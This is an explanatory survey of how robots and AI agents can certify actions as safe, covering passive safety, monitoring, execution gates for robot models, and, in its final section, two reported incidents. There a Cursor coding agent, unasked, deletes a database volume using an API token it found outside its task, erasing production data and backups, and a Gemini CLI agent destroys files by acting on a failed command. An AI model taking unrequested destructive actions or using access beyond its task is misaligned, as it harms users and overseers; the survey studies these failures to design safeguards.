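The limit of 3.5 m/s applies even if the corridor looks empty, because somebody could be walking towards the robot from just beyond its view. The doorway lowers the limit much further because the space the robot can't see is then only 1.5 m away. A person who walks out of it straight towards the robot covers about two thirds of that distance while the robot is stopping. Within 0.32 m of the doorway the robot may not move at all, since a person could cover that distance before the brakes act. Swinging wide of the doorway lets the robot see farther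 into it and speed up once it has seen that nobody is there.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses a theorem prover to show that a more general version of this condition guarantees passive safety, including for robots that steer along curves. This version also covers a robot that speeds up during its reaction time. If the robot in the example could accelerate at 1 m/s² during that time, its speed limit with a 5 m view would fall from about 3.5 to about 3.3 m/s.

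All these limits depend on V. If the person turns out to be a jogger at 3 m/s, a robot that was moving at 3.5 m/s when the jogger was 5 m away will still be going about 1.5 m/s when they meet.

### Whom passive safety leaves exposed

Passive safety doesn't protect anyone who can't avoid a stopped robot. Mitsch and colleagues point out that the robot may stop where an oncoming person or vehicle has no room left to avoid it. A cyclist coming downhill could hit it at full speed, and the robot would still have met its guarantee because it had stopped. Bouraine and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if everything that moves is passively safe, but people running for a train, for example, don't meet that condition.

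A stricter standard, *passive friendly safety*, requires the robot to leave enough room for others to stop too. If a person needs a time τₒ to react and then slows down at a rate bₒ, the gap when the robot stops must be more than

> V²/(2bₒ) + τₒV

If people react in half a second and slow down at 2 m/s², the gap must be 0.64 + 0.80 = 1.44 m. With a 5 m view, the robot's speed limit drops from 3.5 to about 2.7 m/s. At the doorway, only 6 cm of the 1.5 m would remain, so the robot couldn't approach the doorway from there at any speed.

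Even this guarantee protects only people who notice the robot and try to stop. Under the definition in Mitsch and colleagues, the robot still counts as safe if the other party has room to stop but doesn't. For a small child or someone looking at a phone, the guarantee provides only the extra distance.

The same paper defines a looser standard for robots that can't see all around themselves. Under *passive orientation safety*, the robot isn't responsible for a collision with something outside its view, as long as it stayed within the area it could observe. This is reasonable on a road with lanes, where a driver who hits the vehicle in front is normally at fault. It is harder to defend in a corridor, where a person outside the robot's view may not have seen the robot either.

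### What the guarantee costs in a crowd

The growing discs cover the case where a person walking away from the robot instantly turns around and comes back at full speed. *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments* (Liu, Roehm and colleagues) uses people's current velocities to rule this out. It assumes that a pedestrian never exceeds 2 m/s and never changes velocity by more than 0.6 m/s each second, so someone walking away at 1.5 m/s must still be walking away at 0.9 m/s or more a second later.

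With a speed limit alone, a person could be anywhere within 2 m of their starting point after one second. Adding the limit on acceleration, with exact measurements, narrows this to within 0.3 m of the point they would reach at their current velocity, so the robot can follow close behind somebody. Before each command, the robot checks that it could still stop without entering any place a pedestrian could have reached by then. If the check fails, it carries on with the last braking maneuver that passed.

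The researchers compared this method with two others in a simulated hall. One used the worst-case discs of Bouraine and colleagues. The other used a fixed safety field, with an outer zone that slows the robot and an inner zone that stops it. ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, allows this kind of field. The robot had a top speed of 1.5 m/s and shared the hall with 25 or 60 pedestrians. The table gives its average speed in m/s over ten runs of each kind.

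| Method | 25 people: same direction | 25: crossing | 25: oncoming | 60 people: same direction | 60: crossing | 60: oncoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case discs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Fixed safety field | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Velocity-based | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The robot reached its goal in every run and was never moving when a collision happened. But with the worst-case discs, it took almost nine minutes to travel 23 m against a dense oncoming crowd. The velocity-based method cut this to under three minutes, which is still very slow. The simulated pedestrians also tried to avoid the robot, so a less cooperative crowd might delay it longer.

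The extra speed comes from a stronger assumption about people, which Liu and colleagues tested on video of 420 pedestrians in a Zurich street. Out of 20,084 test cases, 241 (1.2%) violated the model, 229 because someone went faster than 2 m/s and 12 because someone changed direction too quickly. The 229 cases would also violate the worst-case disc model if it used the same speed limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that their model suits closed sites, such as factories, where an employer can require people to walk. Elsewhere the robot would need to assume higher limits, or be able to switch to a more cautious model when somebody starts to run.

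The robot must also see a person to use their velocity. It has no velocity for somebody who might step out of a side corridor, so Liu and colleagues say that it must go back to assuming that people can appear at full speed. Their method would raise the 3.5 m/s limit in the example when the people in view are walking away and the robot can see past them, but it would not change the 1.25 m/s limit at the doorway.

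### Planning through unknown space with a way to stop

A planner that plans only within known space has to end every plan with the robot at rest there. This makes the robot slow, because it has usually seen farther by the time it reaches the stopping point. FASTER, a planner for fast drones that Tordesillas, Lopez and How presented in 2019, avoids this by computing two trajectories at a time. The first heads for the goal and may cross unknown space. The second branches off from the first while the drone is still in known free space and brings it to rest there.

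The drone commits only to the part before the branch and to the stopping path. If it finds a new pair of trajectories before it reaches the branch, it keeps going; otherwise, it takes the stopping path. FASTER therefore treats unknown space as passable when choosing a direction and as blocked when making sure the drone can stop. *SCOPE* divides the work between its two graphs similarly.

The stopping path is safe only if known free space stays free. In the corridor with the doorway, a robot that only had to stop inside the space it had seen could travel at 4.9 m/s, because it can see 5 m of empty floor ahead. A passively safe robot may travel at only 1.25 m/s, because it assumes that someone could come out of unknown space. Blocked space and space that may contain a walking person look the same on a map, but the person could also walk onto the floor nearby.

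*Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* applies passive safety to a robot navigating to a goal. The robot must act before it has time to compute a complete route, so it plans part of the way at a time, while still guaranteeing that it will be at rest if any collision occurs.

### Factory robots and the space their cameras cannot see

Robot arms in factories usually work behind fences. To let people come closer, a system can measure the distance between the arm and each person and stop the arm when it gets too small. This is called *speed and separation monitoring*. A technical specification of 2016, ISO/TS 15066, gives a formula for the smallest distance allowed, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates that specification. The *protective separation distance* is

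> S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far part of a body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's position.

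The first three terms are the ones in the speed limit above. If the system doesn't measure how fast people are moving, the specification requires it to assume they are walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s². The first three terms are then 0.85, 0.20 and 0.17 m. With 0.10 m for C, 0.05 m for Z_d and 0.01 m for Z_r, the system must trigger a stop when the person is 1.38 m away, and more than half of that distance allows for the person's walking.

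The formula needs a measured distance to a person, so it can't cover someone the cameras don't see unless the system assigns that person a position. *Intelligent Monitoring of Assembly Operations* (Anderson-Sprecher, 2011), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, cautiously treats all unseen space as if it might contain a person.

The thesis describes a cage 4 m square and 2 m high with a robot arm in the middle and a depth camera in each upper corner. The system divides the cage into 5 cm voxels and starts each one with a 50% probability of being occupied. Camera readings raise or lower that probability. Every voxel at or above a threshold of at most 50% counts as a possible person, so a voxel that no camera has seen always counts. The system then enlarges these regions by the distance a person could move before the arm stops. It does the same for the arm and halts it if the two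 enlarged regions meet.

Most solid objects would trigger this rule permanently, because cameras can't see inside them. The system therefore records the empty cage at startup, after an operator has checked that nobody is inside. It works out which unseen voxels an object with a 10 cm radius could reach from the open sides of the cage without passing through anything solid. It treats the rest as the insides of furniture and ignores them. Certifying unseen space this way relies on the operator's check and on the furniture staying where it is.

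The four cameras also have to take their images at the same moment. If one camera records a spot as empty and another detects a worker's arm there a fraction of a second later, the outdated reading can cancel the correct one and erase the arm from the map.

Anderson-Sprecher adds up the delays to find how far ahead the system must look. Producing the map of people takes 180 milliseconds, comparing it with the arm's position takes 10, and stopping the arm takes 20. If a person moves just after an image is taken, the system may also wait up to 100 milliseconds for the next one. The total is about 0.3 seconds, in which somebody moving at 2 m/s covers 0.6 m.

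The tests used much smaller margins, 15 cm around people and 15 cm around the arm. The arm stopped 34 cm from a dummy and 25 cm from a person's torso, and it stopped without a collision when somebody walked through its workspace, but its top speed was only 16 cm/s. By the thesis's figures, somebody walking at 2 m/s could have covered the combined 30 cm before the arm stopped. The tests therefore show that the method works at low speeds, but not that these margins would protect a worker who walks in quickly.

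As the arm moves, it blocks some cameras' view of part of the cage, and changes in what the cameras could see made the system falsely detect a person at the robot's base. Margins four times as wide would make this problem worse, because such errors could then stop the arm repeatedly. The cage contained almost nothing besides the robot, and according to the thesis, a cluttered cage would probably cause more trouble.

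### Looking where the robot is about to move

Fixed cameras can watch the whole cage, but a household robot usually has one camera and must choose where to point it. Hu and colleagues built a system that points the camera at the space the robot is about to sweep, including space it has already seen, so it gets a fresh view before it arrives. Their robot, a Fetch, has a wheeled base, one arm and a camera on a head that turns and tilts. It has to find its way through an unfamiliar room and pick up an object.

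While the robot moves, the system gives every point in its future swept volume a weight. The weight is higher if the robot will reach the point soon, if it will be moving fast there, and if the point is at a moderate distance, where the robot still has time to react. The system then tries a grid of head directions and picks the one that brings the most total weight into view. When the robot is standing still and planning a grasp, the system points the camera at the target instead. Each cycle takes about 0.1 seconds, or 0.15 if the robot has to find a new path.

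The main test had 400 simulated tasks, made from 20 rooms and 20 objects. In the dynamic version, an obstacle the height of a person started about 1.45 m ahead of the robot and moved across its route at 0.12 m/s. The researchers compared the full system with a version that ignored speed when choosing where to look, and with a conventional method in which the robot drives to a chosen spot with its arm tucked in before reaching for the object. They ran each method five times.

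| Method | Static: success | Static: collision | Dynamic: success | Dynamic: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 70.3% | 5.0% | 57.9% | 13.9% |
| Without speed weighting | 62.2% | 12.3% | 51.5% | 18.1% |
| Drive, then reach | 54.0% | 7.7% | 48.6% | 7.5% |

When the robot did not look first at the parts of its route where it would be moving fast, collisions more than doubled in static rooms and rose by almost a third in dynamic ones, while other kinds of failure changed little. The full system also completed more tasks than the conventional method in both kinds of room.

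The paper's abstract says that the system significantly reduces collisions, but in dynamic rooms it collided almost twice as often as the conventional method. The paper doesn't discuss this result. Part of the difference may come from tucking in the arm, which makes the robot's swept volume smaller. The conventional method also gave up more often because it found no plan (18.1% of trials against 10.7%), which left it fewer chances to collide.

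The moving obstacle was also very slow. A person at 1.6 m/s moves 13 times as fast, so floor that stays certified for 10 seconds next to the simulated obstacle would stay certified for less than one second next to that person. On the real robot, the full system succeeded in 65% of 20 static trials and 55% of 20 dynamic ones. The researchers didn't run the other methods on the real robot, because they thought those might damage it or its surroundings.

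Hu and colleagues found that the remaining collisions happened when an obstacle entered a space the robot had already seen was free, coming from a neighboring area that the camera wasn't watching. They suggest pointing the camera at the places these obstacles could come from, such as the edge of a blind corner near the route. Bouraine and colleagues' growing discs start from the same edges, but their robot slows down for a blind corner even if it never gets to look around it. The system for the Fetch tries to see as much of the swept volume as it can, but the robot moves whether or not it has seen all of it.

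Old observations also caused the opposite error. The map removes an obstacle only when the camera looks through the place where it stood, so an obstacle that left after the camera turned away stayed on the map and could block a free path. The researchers propose letting unconfirmed obstacles fade from the map, but the system would have to keep the static ones that are merely hidden, since deleting a chair that is still there is more dangerous than keeping a person who has left.

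The path planner also doesn't account for whether the camera will be able to see the path it chooses. Driving backwards is the worst case, because the camera can't turn far enough to see behind the robot. The 2019 planner of Goretkin and colleagues would have the robot look down a hallway before reversing into it, but among moving people, what the robot saw starts to become outdated as soon as it turns around.

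## Household robots whose actions affect more than the space they cross

The robots described so far could do harm only through a collision. A household robot can start a fire even when its whole swept volume is clear, because a hob it turns on heats whatever stands on it. A glass it nudges may roll off the table, and a cup of tea it carries can spill without touching anything. The affected set of a household action has to include these effects, but the robot can use a camera to certify only some of them as safe.

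### What moving a pan could affect

Suppose a robot has to lift a pan of soup off a lit hob and set it down on the worktop.

| What the move could affect | What a camera can show | What the camera leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The space that the arm and pan cross | Whether the visible part is empty | Anything hidden behind the pan |
| Objects that the pan could push | Where they stand | How easily they tip or slide |
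| The soup | How full the pan is, if it has no lid | How hot the soup is |
| The grip on the handle | Where the fingers will close | Whether the handle is loose |
| The burner left uncovered | A flame or the position of the knob | Whether a dark electric plate is still hot |
| The worktop | Whether there is a clear spot | Whether the surface can take the heat |
| Whatever touches the burner later | Nothing yet | Whether the robot will have turned it off by then |

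The swept volume covers only the first row. The robot arm of Chintalapudi and colleagues checked a little more, because it also had to see a surface to grip and something to support the object.

To predict some effects, the robot must account for how it moves as well as what it sees. When a pan of soup accelerates sideways at a steady 1 m/s², the surface tilts by about 1 cm for every 10 cm of width, so in a pan 24 cm wide the soup rises 1.2 cm at the rim. If the camera shows that the soup is only 1 cm below the rim, the robot must accelerate more gently. At 0.5 m/s² the soup rises 0.6 cm, although a sudden start makes it slosh higher.

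Other sensors and physical tests can fill some of the gaps. A thermal camera can detect a hot plate, and the robot can test the handle by lifting the pan a centimeter. But the robot can't check the last row by observation, because those events haven't happened yet. It has to turn the burner off, so the safety of lifting the pan depends partly on a later action.

### Measuring the clearance again before driving

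Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, describe Thea, a system in which a vision-language model controls a robot by calling tools such as "pick up" and "open drawer". The model makes one call at a time. For a short move of the robot's base, Thea does the following:

1. It gives the model current camera images and the distance to the nearest obstacle in front, behind, left and right.
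2. The model requests a move. On the main test robot, one request can cover at most 0.8 m or a turn of 30°.
3. Thea measures the four distances again.
4. If there is room for only part of a straight move, Thea shortens it.

Thea also takes a fresh reading before longer trips across a room, because somebody may have stepped in front of the robot while the model was deciding. It blocks the trip if the robot has no space to move in any direction. These checks run in ordinary code that the model can't skip.

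This is Thea's main safety check, and it covers only the base. It does not account for soup or a hot burner. The researchers call their safety work an initial attempt and leave force limits and safety around people unresolved.

After each action by the arm, a second model compares the camera images with a short description of what should now be true. If it reports success, Thea updates its record of where things are. If it reports failure, it also gives a reason, such as that the robot stopped too far from the bottle. Wang and colleagues tested this evaluator on 90 moments from robot runs, 30 each from completed, unfinished and failed actions. It judged 84 correctly (93.3%). In all six errors, it reported success too early or for an action that had failed.

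Such an error can put a false entry into Thea's record. If the evaluator wrongly confirms that the robot has picked up a cup, Thea will treat the cup as held when it may still be on the table. Even a correct verdict can miss damage, because the description of a successful pickup might not include a glass that the arm knocked over on the way.

In tests on a real robot, Thea completed more tasks than the rival methods at all three levels of difficulty, with 20 attempts per method at the two easier levels and 15 at the hardest. The team attributes much of this to retrying after a failure. It calculates that a robot that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes a five-step task 33% of the time without retries and 91% with up to five attempts per step. But the calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no harm and can simply be repeated, which isn't true if the robot drops a pan of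 soup.

### One change at a time

*ETA* applies a similar check to every action that changes the world. Its full version has 44 tools, each labeled by whether it only reads, plans, keeps records or changes the world. The model may group reading and planning calls together, but it may request only one world-changing action at a time. The execution gate blocks that action if the model hasn't confirmed its target, if a safety check fails or if required evidence is missing. The robot must then make the new observation described in the first section.

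Observing the scene again after each action prevents one unnoticed mistake from leading to several more. If the robot knocks over a bottle, it can see the fallen bottle before it reaches for the next object. But the new observation comes too late to prevent the first accident, so the safety check before each action still depends on somebody having listed "bottle may fall" among the possible effects.

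The rule also responds to the robot's actions, but a hob keeps heating whether or not the robot acts. In the main simulated test, each turn, including the model's decision time, took about 34 seconds in successful runs and 41 seconds in failed ones, which is long enough for soup to boil over.

That test used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The full system, with GPT-5.6 Luna as its planner, succeeded in 56 of 400 attempts (14%). Of the 344 failed attempts, 215 ran out of time and 66 ended when the system asked for human help and no one was available to respond.

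A lighter version gives the robot only three tools, which look at the scene, convert an image point to a position in space, and move the gripper. With the stronger planner GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 92 of 130 tasks on the first attempt and 117 within five. With Luna it solved only 21 on the first attempt, so the planner probably accounts for most of the improvement over the full system. Before the gripper closes, the movement tool draws it at its intended position, so the planner can check the grasp without touching anything. Sol used this preview more often than the two weaker planners did.

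The figure of 117 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. In a real kitchen, the failed attempts would have consequences too. The success measure records only whether the robot completed the task, so it doesn't show how often the gate prevented damage. *ETA* reports two development runs on a real arm, including one complete transfer of a sponge to a tray, and warns that simulation results do not imply physical safety.

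### Safety rules that a program can run

*RoboSafe* (2025) comes closest to listing the effects in the pan example. It adds a second vision-language model that checks each action the robot's planner proposes. The model writes safety rules as short pieces of Python code, which the system runs.

Some rules concern the present situation. Turning on a microwave is safe if it contains only food and dangerous if it contains a metal fork. To check an action of this kind, RoboSafe works as follows:

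1. The model lists the objects in view, with properties such as whether they are switched on or sharp.
2. The system finds the three most relevant cases in a memory that starts with eight examples.
3. The model uses them to work out what could go wrong and writes rules for the proposed action.
4. The system runs the rules and blocks the action if any of them detects a hazard.

Other rules concern the order of actions. When a task begins, the model uses the instruction to identify which actions must come before, after or immediately after others. One rule requires the robot to turn a stove off within two steps of turning it on. If the robot is about to break the rule, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and returns to the original plan. This rule covers the case in the last row of the pan table, but its limit is measured in steps instead of minutes. At the pace of the ETA test, two steps would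 take more than a minute.

The researchers tested RoboSafe on household tasks in a simulator, with three planners. They compared it with ThinkSafe, which has a model judge how harmful each action is; Poex, which puts safety rules in the planner's instructions; AgentSpec, which uses rules written by people; and GuardAgent, a safeguard designed for software agents. The table gives averages over the three planners.

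| Safeguard | Dangerous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| Poex | 74.9% | 39.1% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

ThinkSafe stopped nearly as many dangerous tasks as RoboSafe, but it also stopped most safe tasks, which RoboSafe mostly allowed. RoboSafe did much worse on long tasks, where the order of actions matters. It more than tripled the number of safe plans compared with using no safeguard, but almost two thirds of plans were still unsafe or incomplete.

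The rules also allow an action unless they detect a hazard, rather than requiring evidence that it is safe. A RoboSafe rule returns 1 if it detects a hazard and 0 otherwise, with no third value for "unknown". If the closed microwave door hides the fork, the fork won't be in the list of visible objects, and a rule that searches the list for metal will return 0. The robot may then turn the microwave on. Under the rule A(a) ⊆ K, it would have to open the door and look first. The lunar rover's looser gate had the same flaw with unknown preconditions.

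The published examples don't test whether the checker can discover a hidden hazard. One instruction tells the robot to put a fork in the microwave and turn it on, and another tells it to pour water on a running laptop, so both name the hazard. In two demonstrations with a real arm, *RoboSafe* stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure lying below, but the dangerous object was in plain view both times.

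### Learning by touch whether a bottle will tip

Some properties of an object can't be seen, however good the camera's view. Two opaque bottles that look identical may differ in weight, and a push that slides one may tip the other over. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) propose a way for a robot to learn such differences without tipping anything too far.

The robot has to cross a table by pushing objects out of its way. A state is safe if no object tilts by more than a set angle. The robot begins in a *known safe set*, a group of states where it always has an action that keeps it safe. Someone has to supply this set because the method can only extend space that is already certified. The camera-equipped robots had the same problem with the floor under their bodies.

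As the robot moves, it measures how far the objects tilt. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error, then estimates the tilt in states the robot hasn't tried, with an upper bound u and a lower bound l. If u is below the limit, the state counts as safe. If only l is below the limit, the state might be safe, so the robot must not enter it yet but can try to learn more about it from nearby. *SCOPE* used its certified and optimistic graphs in the same way.

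The method also assumes that the tilt can't change faster than a known rate L as the state changes. A safe state z can therefore certify a new state x at distance d if

> u(z) + L × d ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is 15°, the tilt at z is at most 6°, and it rises by at most 2° for each centimeter the gripper moves relative to the bottle. The robot can then certify states up to 4.5 cm from z, since 6 + (2 × 4.5) = 15. After measuring the tilt at one of them, it may be able to extend the safe set again. In practice, the method also subtracts a small allowance for noise.

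A push doesn't always have the same result, so every state the robot might end up in must be safe, not just the intended one. The robot must also be able to get back to the earlier safe set from any of those states. The complete version of the method enforces both conditions on a finite grid. For continuous motion, Shinde and colleagues drop the guarantee that the robot can get back, so it could get stuck in a state that is itself safe.

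The robot records its position relative to the bottle, so that what it learns still applies when the bottle moves. For example, it can reuse a measurement from the middle of the table near the edge. This works only if the bottle responds to a push in the same way everywhere, which the researchers assume. But if half of the bottle's base hangs over the edge, a push that was safe in the middle can send it to the floor. The researchers also assume that the robot can observe the full state and that contact between objects has little effect on safety, so the method doesn't account for one bottle knocking over another.

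If the robot finds no safe way forward, the method can narrow the margin of error in small steps, down to a set minimum, until more states count as safe. The robot can report this change to a user or make it automatically. Making it automatically weakens the certificate when the robot already has too little evidence.

### When each kind of safety can be certified

The pan example raises questions that the robot can't answer all at once. It may know from its instructions that it is allowed to move the pan, but it has to look to find out whether the worktop is clear, and it finds out whether the soup stays in the pan only while carrying it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* builds a general argument on this pattern. It divides safety into three questions:

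- Does the plan match what the user wants and what the rules allow? The system can check this before observing the world.
- Is the present situation one in which the robot is approved to act? This requires an estimate of the state of the world.
- Does the motion stay safe? This requires measurements while the robot moves.

According to the position paper, the information for these checks becomes available in a strict order, so a safe agent needs at least three separately certified layers, each relying on the one before. A design with fewer layers would either leave a question unanswered or recreate the three stages inside one component.

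The paper's example fits this order poorly. A care robot has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, and its plan passes the first layer. The second layer then detects that Room 15 is restricted because of a clinical procedure. This restriction is a matter of permission, but the robot learns of it by observing the world. The paper lists access rules and privacy among the second layer's checks. The second layer also runs both before and during execution, and a failure in the second or third layer can send the plan back to the first.

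The third question can also sometimes be answered before the robot moves. For example, Bouraine and colleagues' robot checks that its motion is passively safe before it carries out each command.

Even if the information did arrive in a strict order, this would show only how early each check can happen. A single gate just before an action could check both permission and the state of the room, since it would have all the information by then. The paper's reply that such a gate contains the stages in hidden form is fair, but it means that whether there are three layers depends largely on how one counts them.

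The paper has a better practical reason to keep the checks separate. Designers can then measure how often each one fails and combine the results:

> P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that each layer's guarantee holds. If each is 99%, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time, even if the failures are related. If each is 95%, the bound falls to 85%. However, according to the paper, nobody can derive these probabilities for language-model agents, and standard methods for estimating them don't apply because each step of a run depends on the earlier ones.

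The argument therefore supports the more modest conclusion that each kind of certificate has an earliest time at which it can be issued, and that a later event can cancel the certificate. Permission to move the pan may lapse when a child walks into the kitchen, so the robot should recheck it along with everything else.

### Effects that nobody listed

Every gate described here can test only the effects that its designers, or its model, thought to represent. If L is the set of those effects, the gate tests

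> A(a) ∩ L ⊆ K

A(a) ∩ L is the part of A(a) that is also in L. If an entry in L is unknown, the robot can detect that and stop to look. But the gate doesn't check for effects outside L, so it releases the action as if they were impossible. For Thea's check on base motion, L contains obstacles in four directions. For the robot among the bottles, L contains the angle of each bottle, so a bottle that stays upright while leaking onto a power socket would count as safe.

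The list for the pan is incomplete too. It leaves out steam setting off a smoke alarm and a cat following the smell of the soup onto the hob. Making more observations with the same list would not reveal either omission.

A system can try to extend its own list of hazards. RoboSafe adds new cases to its memory as it works, provided their rules run without errors, but a rule can do so and still describe the wrong hazard. *ETA* applies a stricter test to the lessons its agent draws from experience. They must reproduce an earlier success and then improve results on new tasks without weakening safety. None of the lessons in its five studies passed. In one study, using them reduced the agent's successes from 4 in 30 attempts to 1 in 30. Those lessons were about how to complete tasks, not which hazards to look for, but they show that an agent's own account of its mistakes may be worth little until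 someone tests it.

A robot can also reduce the risk of unlisted effects by touching fewer things. In one demonstration, Thea tidied a desk that held an empty juice bottle, a laptop connected to a power bank, and several other items. It threw away the bottle and left everything else alone, including items whose condition it couldn't determine. The rule about what to leave alone was part of a page of written advice for the model. Wang and colleagues note that the model may weigh such advice but can't skip the check on base motion.

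## Two software agents that destroyed data they had not checked

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands. It can often find out what an action would affect far more easily than a robot can, because listing a folder or querying a database takes very little time and changes nothing. Two agents, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026, ran destructive commands without checking first. Both users lost data, and only one recovered it.

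### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

Anuraag Gupta, who leads a product team at the cybersecurity company Cyware, was experimenting with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to Slashdot, which quoted a Mashable report, he asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, an entry in a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and a news report in the AI Incident Database give the order of events:

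1. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, and no folder appeared.
3. The agent continued as if the folder existed and ran a series of move commands, which overwrote all but one of the files.

Gupta then couldn't find the new folder, and the old one was empty. LatestLY reports that he asked the agent to put the files back. The agent kept trying to move them out of the folder that didn't exist, then gave up.

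Moving files to a folder that doesn't exist can destroy them. A move command puts a file inside the destination if it is an existing folder, but if nothing has that name, the command usually renames the file to that name. The next file moved to the same destination then replaces the first.

The table illustrates this with three invented files and a folder called `project`. It assumes that the commands overwrite files without asking. On Windows, that depends on how the commands are run, and dev.ua's *I have completely and catastrophically failed you* says Gupta was using Windows.

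| Command | Assumed effect | Actual effect | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create `project` | The folder exists | Nothing has that name | List the parent folder |
| Move `notes.txt` to `project` | The notes are in the folder | The notes are now a file called `project` | Confirm that `project` is a folder |
| Move `app.py` to `project` | Both files are in the folder | The program replaces the notes | Confirm that the move would overwrite nothing |
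| Move `data.csv` to `project` | All three files are in the folder | The data replaces the program | The same |
| Move the contents of `project` back | All three files return | There is no folder to empty, and only the data survives | List `project` |

Each move could affect the file being moved and whatever already had the destination's name. For the second move, that included the notes. The agent didn't know whether the name referred to a folder, a file or nothing. It could have found out before the first move by listing the parent folder after running `mkdir`.

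Reading the result of `mkdir` might also have been enough, if the command printed an error. If it failed silently, only a directory listing would have revealed the problem.

Asking a person to approve each command would probably not have helped. Osmani's *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks* explains that the program shows the user a proposed command and asks for a yes or no. But the move commands would have looked reasonable to anyone who believed the folder existed. To spot the mistake, the user would have needed to see the state of the disk as well as the command.

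In its last message, the agent said security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder (reproduced in Gupta's Hacker News thread: anuraag2601, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*). If that was true, and the destination was outside that folder, the agent could send files to a place it couldn't inspect. Under the rule, it would have had to choose a destination it could see, or ask Gupta to check.

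### A staging task that deleted a production database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It has a *production* environment, which customers use, and a *staging* environment for testing changes. It ran both on Railway, a hosting company. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to April 24, 2026.

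The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
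3. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway the command `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID.

Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

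PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars that Saturday, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it that Sunday. Cooper told ABC News that this took 30 minutes from when his team connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

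#### What the volume's ID referred to

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The guess was natural, since Railway's *Environments* page says that all changes to a service apply to a single environment.

Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a *volume instance*, which is that volume in one environment. A reply in *Volume Limit Counting Issue*, a support thread started by damienen, explains that volumes for the same service in different environments don't count separately towards a project's limit. One volume ID can therefore refer to storage in both staging and production, and the agent's command contained a volume ID but no environment.

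This is probably what happened to PocketOS, though the agent may instead have used the ID of a volume that existed only in production. Crane's and Railway's accounts don't show which happened.

The command's affected set was the data in every environment the volume belonged to, plus the volume's backups. The agent hadn't found out which environments those were. Railway's interface has a read-only call that lists a project's volumes, and another that gives the details of a volume in a given environment. The agent could have made both calls with the token it had. It could also have used Railway's command for listing the files on a volume, which lets the user choose the environment. The agent should have stopped if any of these calls had connected the ID to production or failed to rule that out.

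The documentation listed what else the deletion would affect. The guide to the interface describes `volumeDelete` as permanently deleting the volume and all its data, and Railway's *Backups* page includes the caveat that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

*Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reports that another Railway customer had lost production data through the same command eleven days earlier. The customer's database had two volumes attached at the same location, which stopped it from starting, and the customer deleted the wrong one. The customer needed to check which volume held the data, for instance by listing the files on each. Checking the environment might not have helped, because both volumes were attached to the same database.

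A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to volumes deleted through Railway's website. Railway therefore knew about this difference before the PocketOS incident.

### What a check could have prevented

The Gemini agent destroyed data because it didn't confirm the result of a command. The PocketOS agent did so because it made a wrong assumption about scope, used a credential that gave it far more access than its task required, and ran a command that could delete the backups along with the data.

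A check before execution would have caught the first two. The check has to examine the actual state, because a success message can be wrong. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user reports that `volumeDelete` returned "true" for a volume that was still there afterwards. An agent that trusted the message would have made a mistake similar to the Gemini agent's. Software can run such checks automatically before each tool call.

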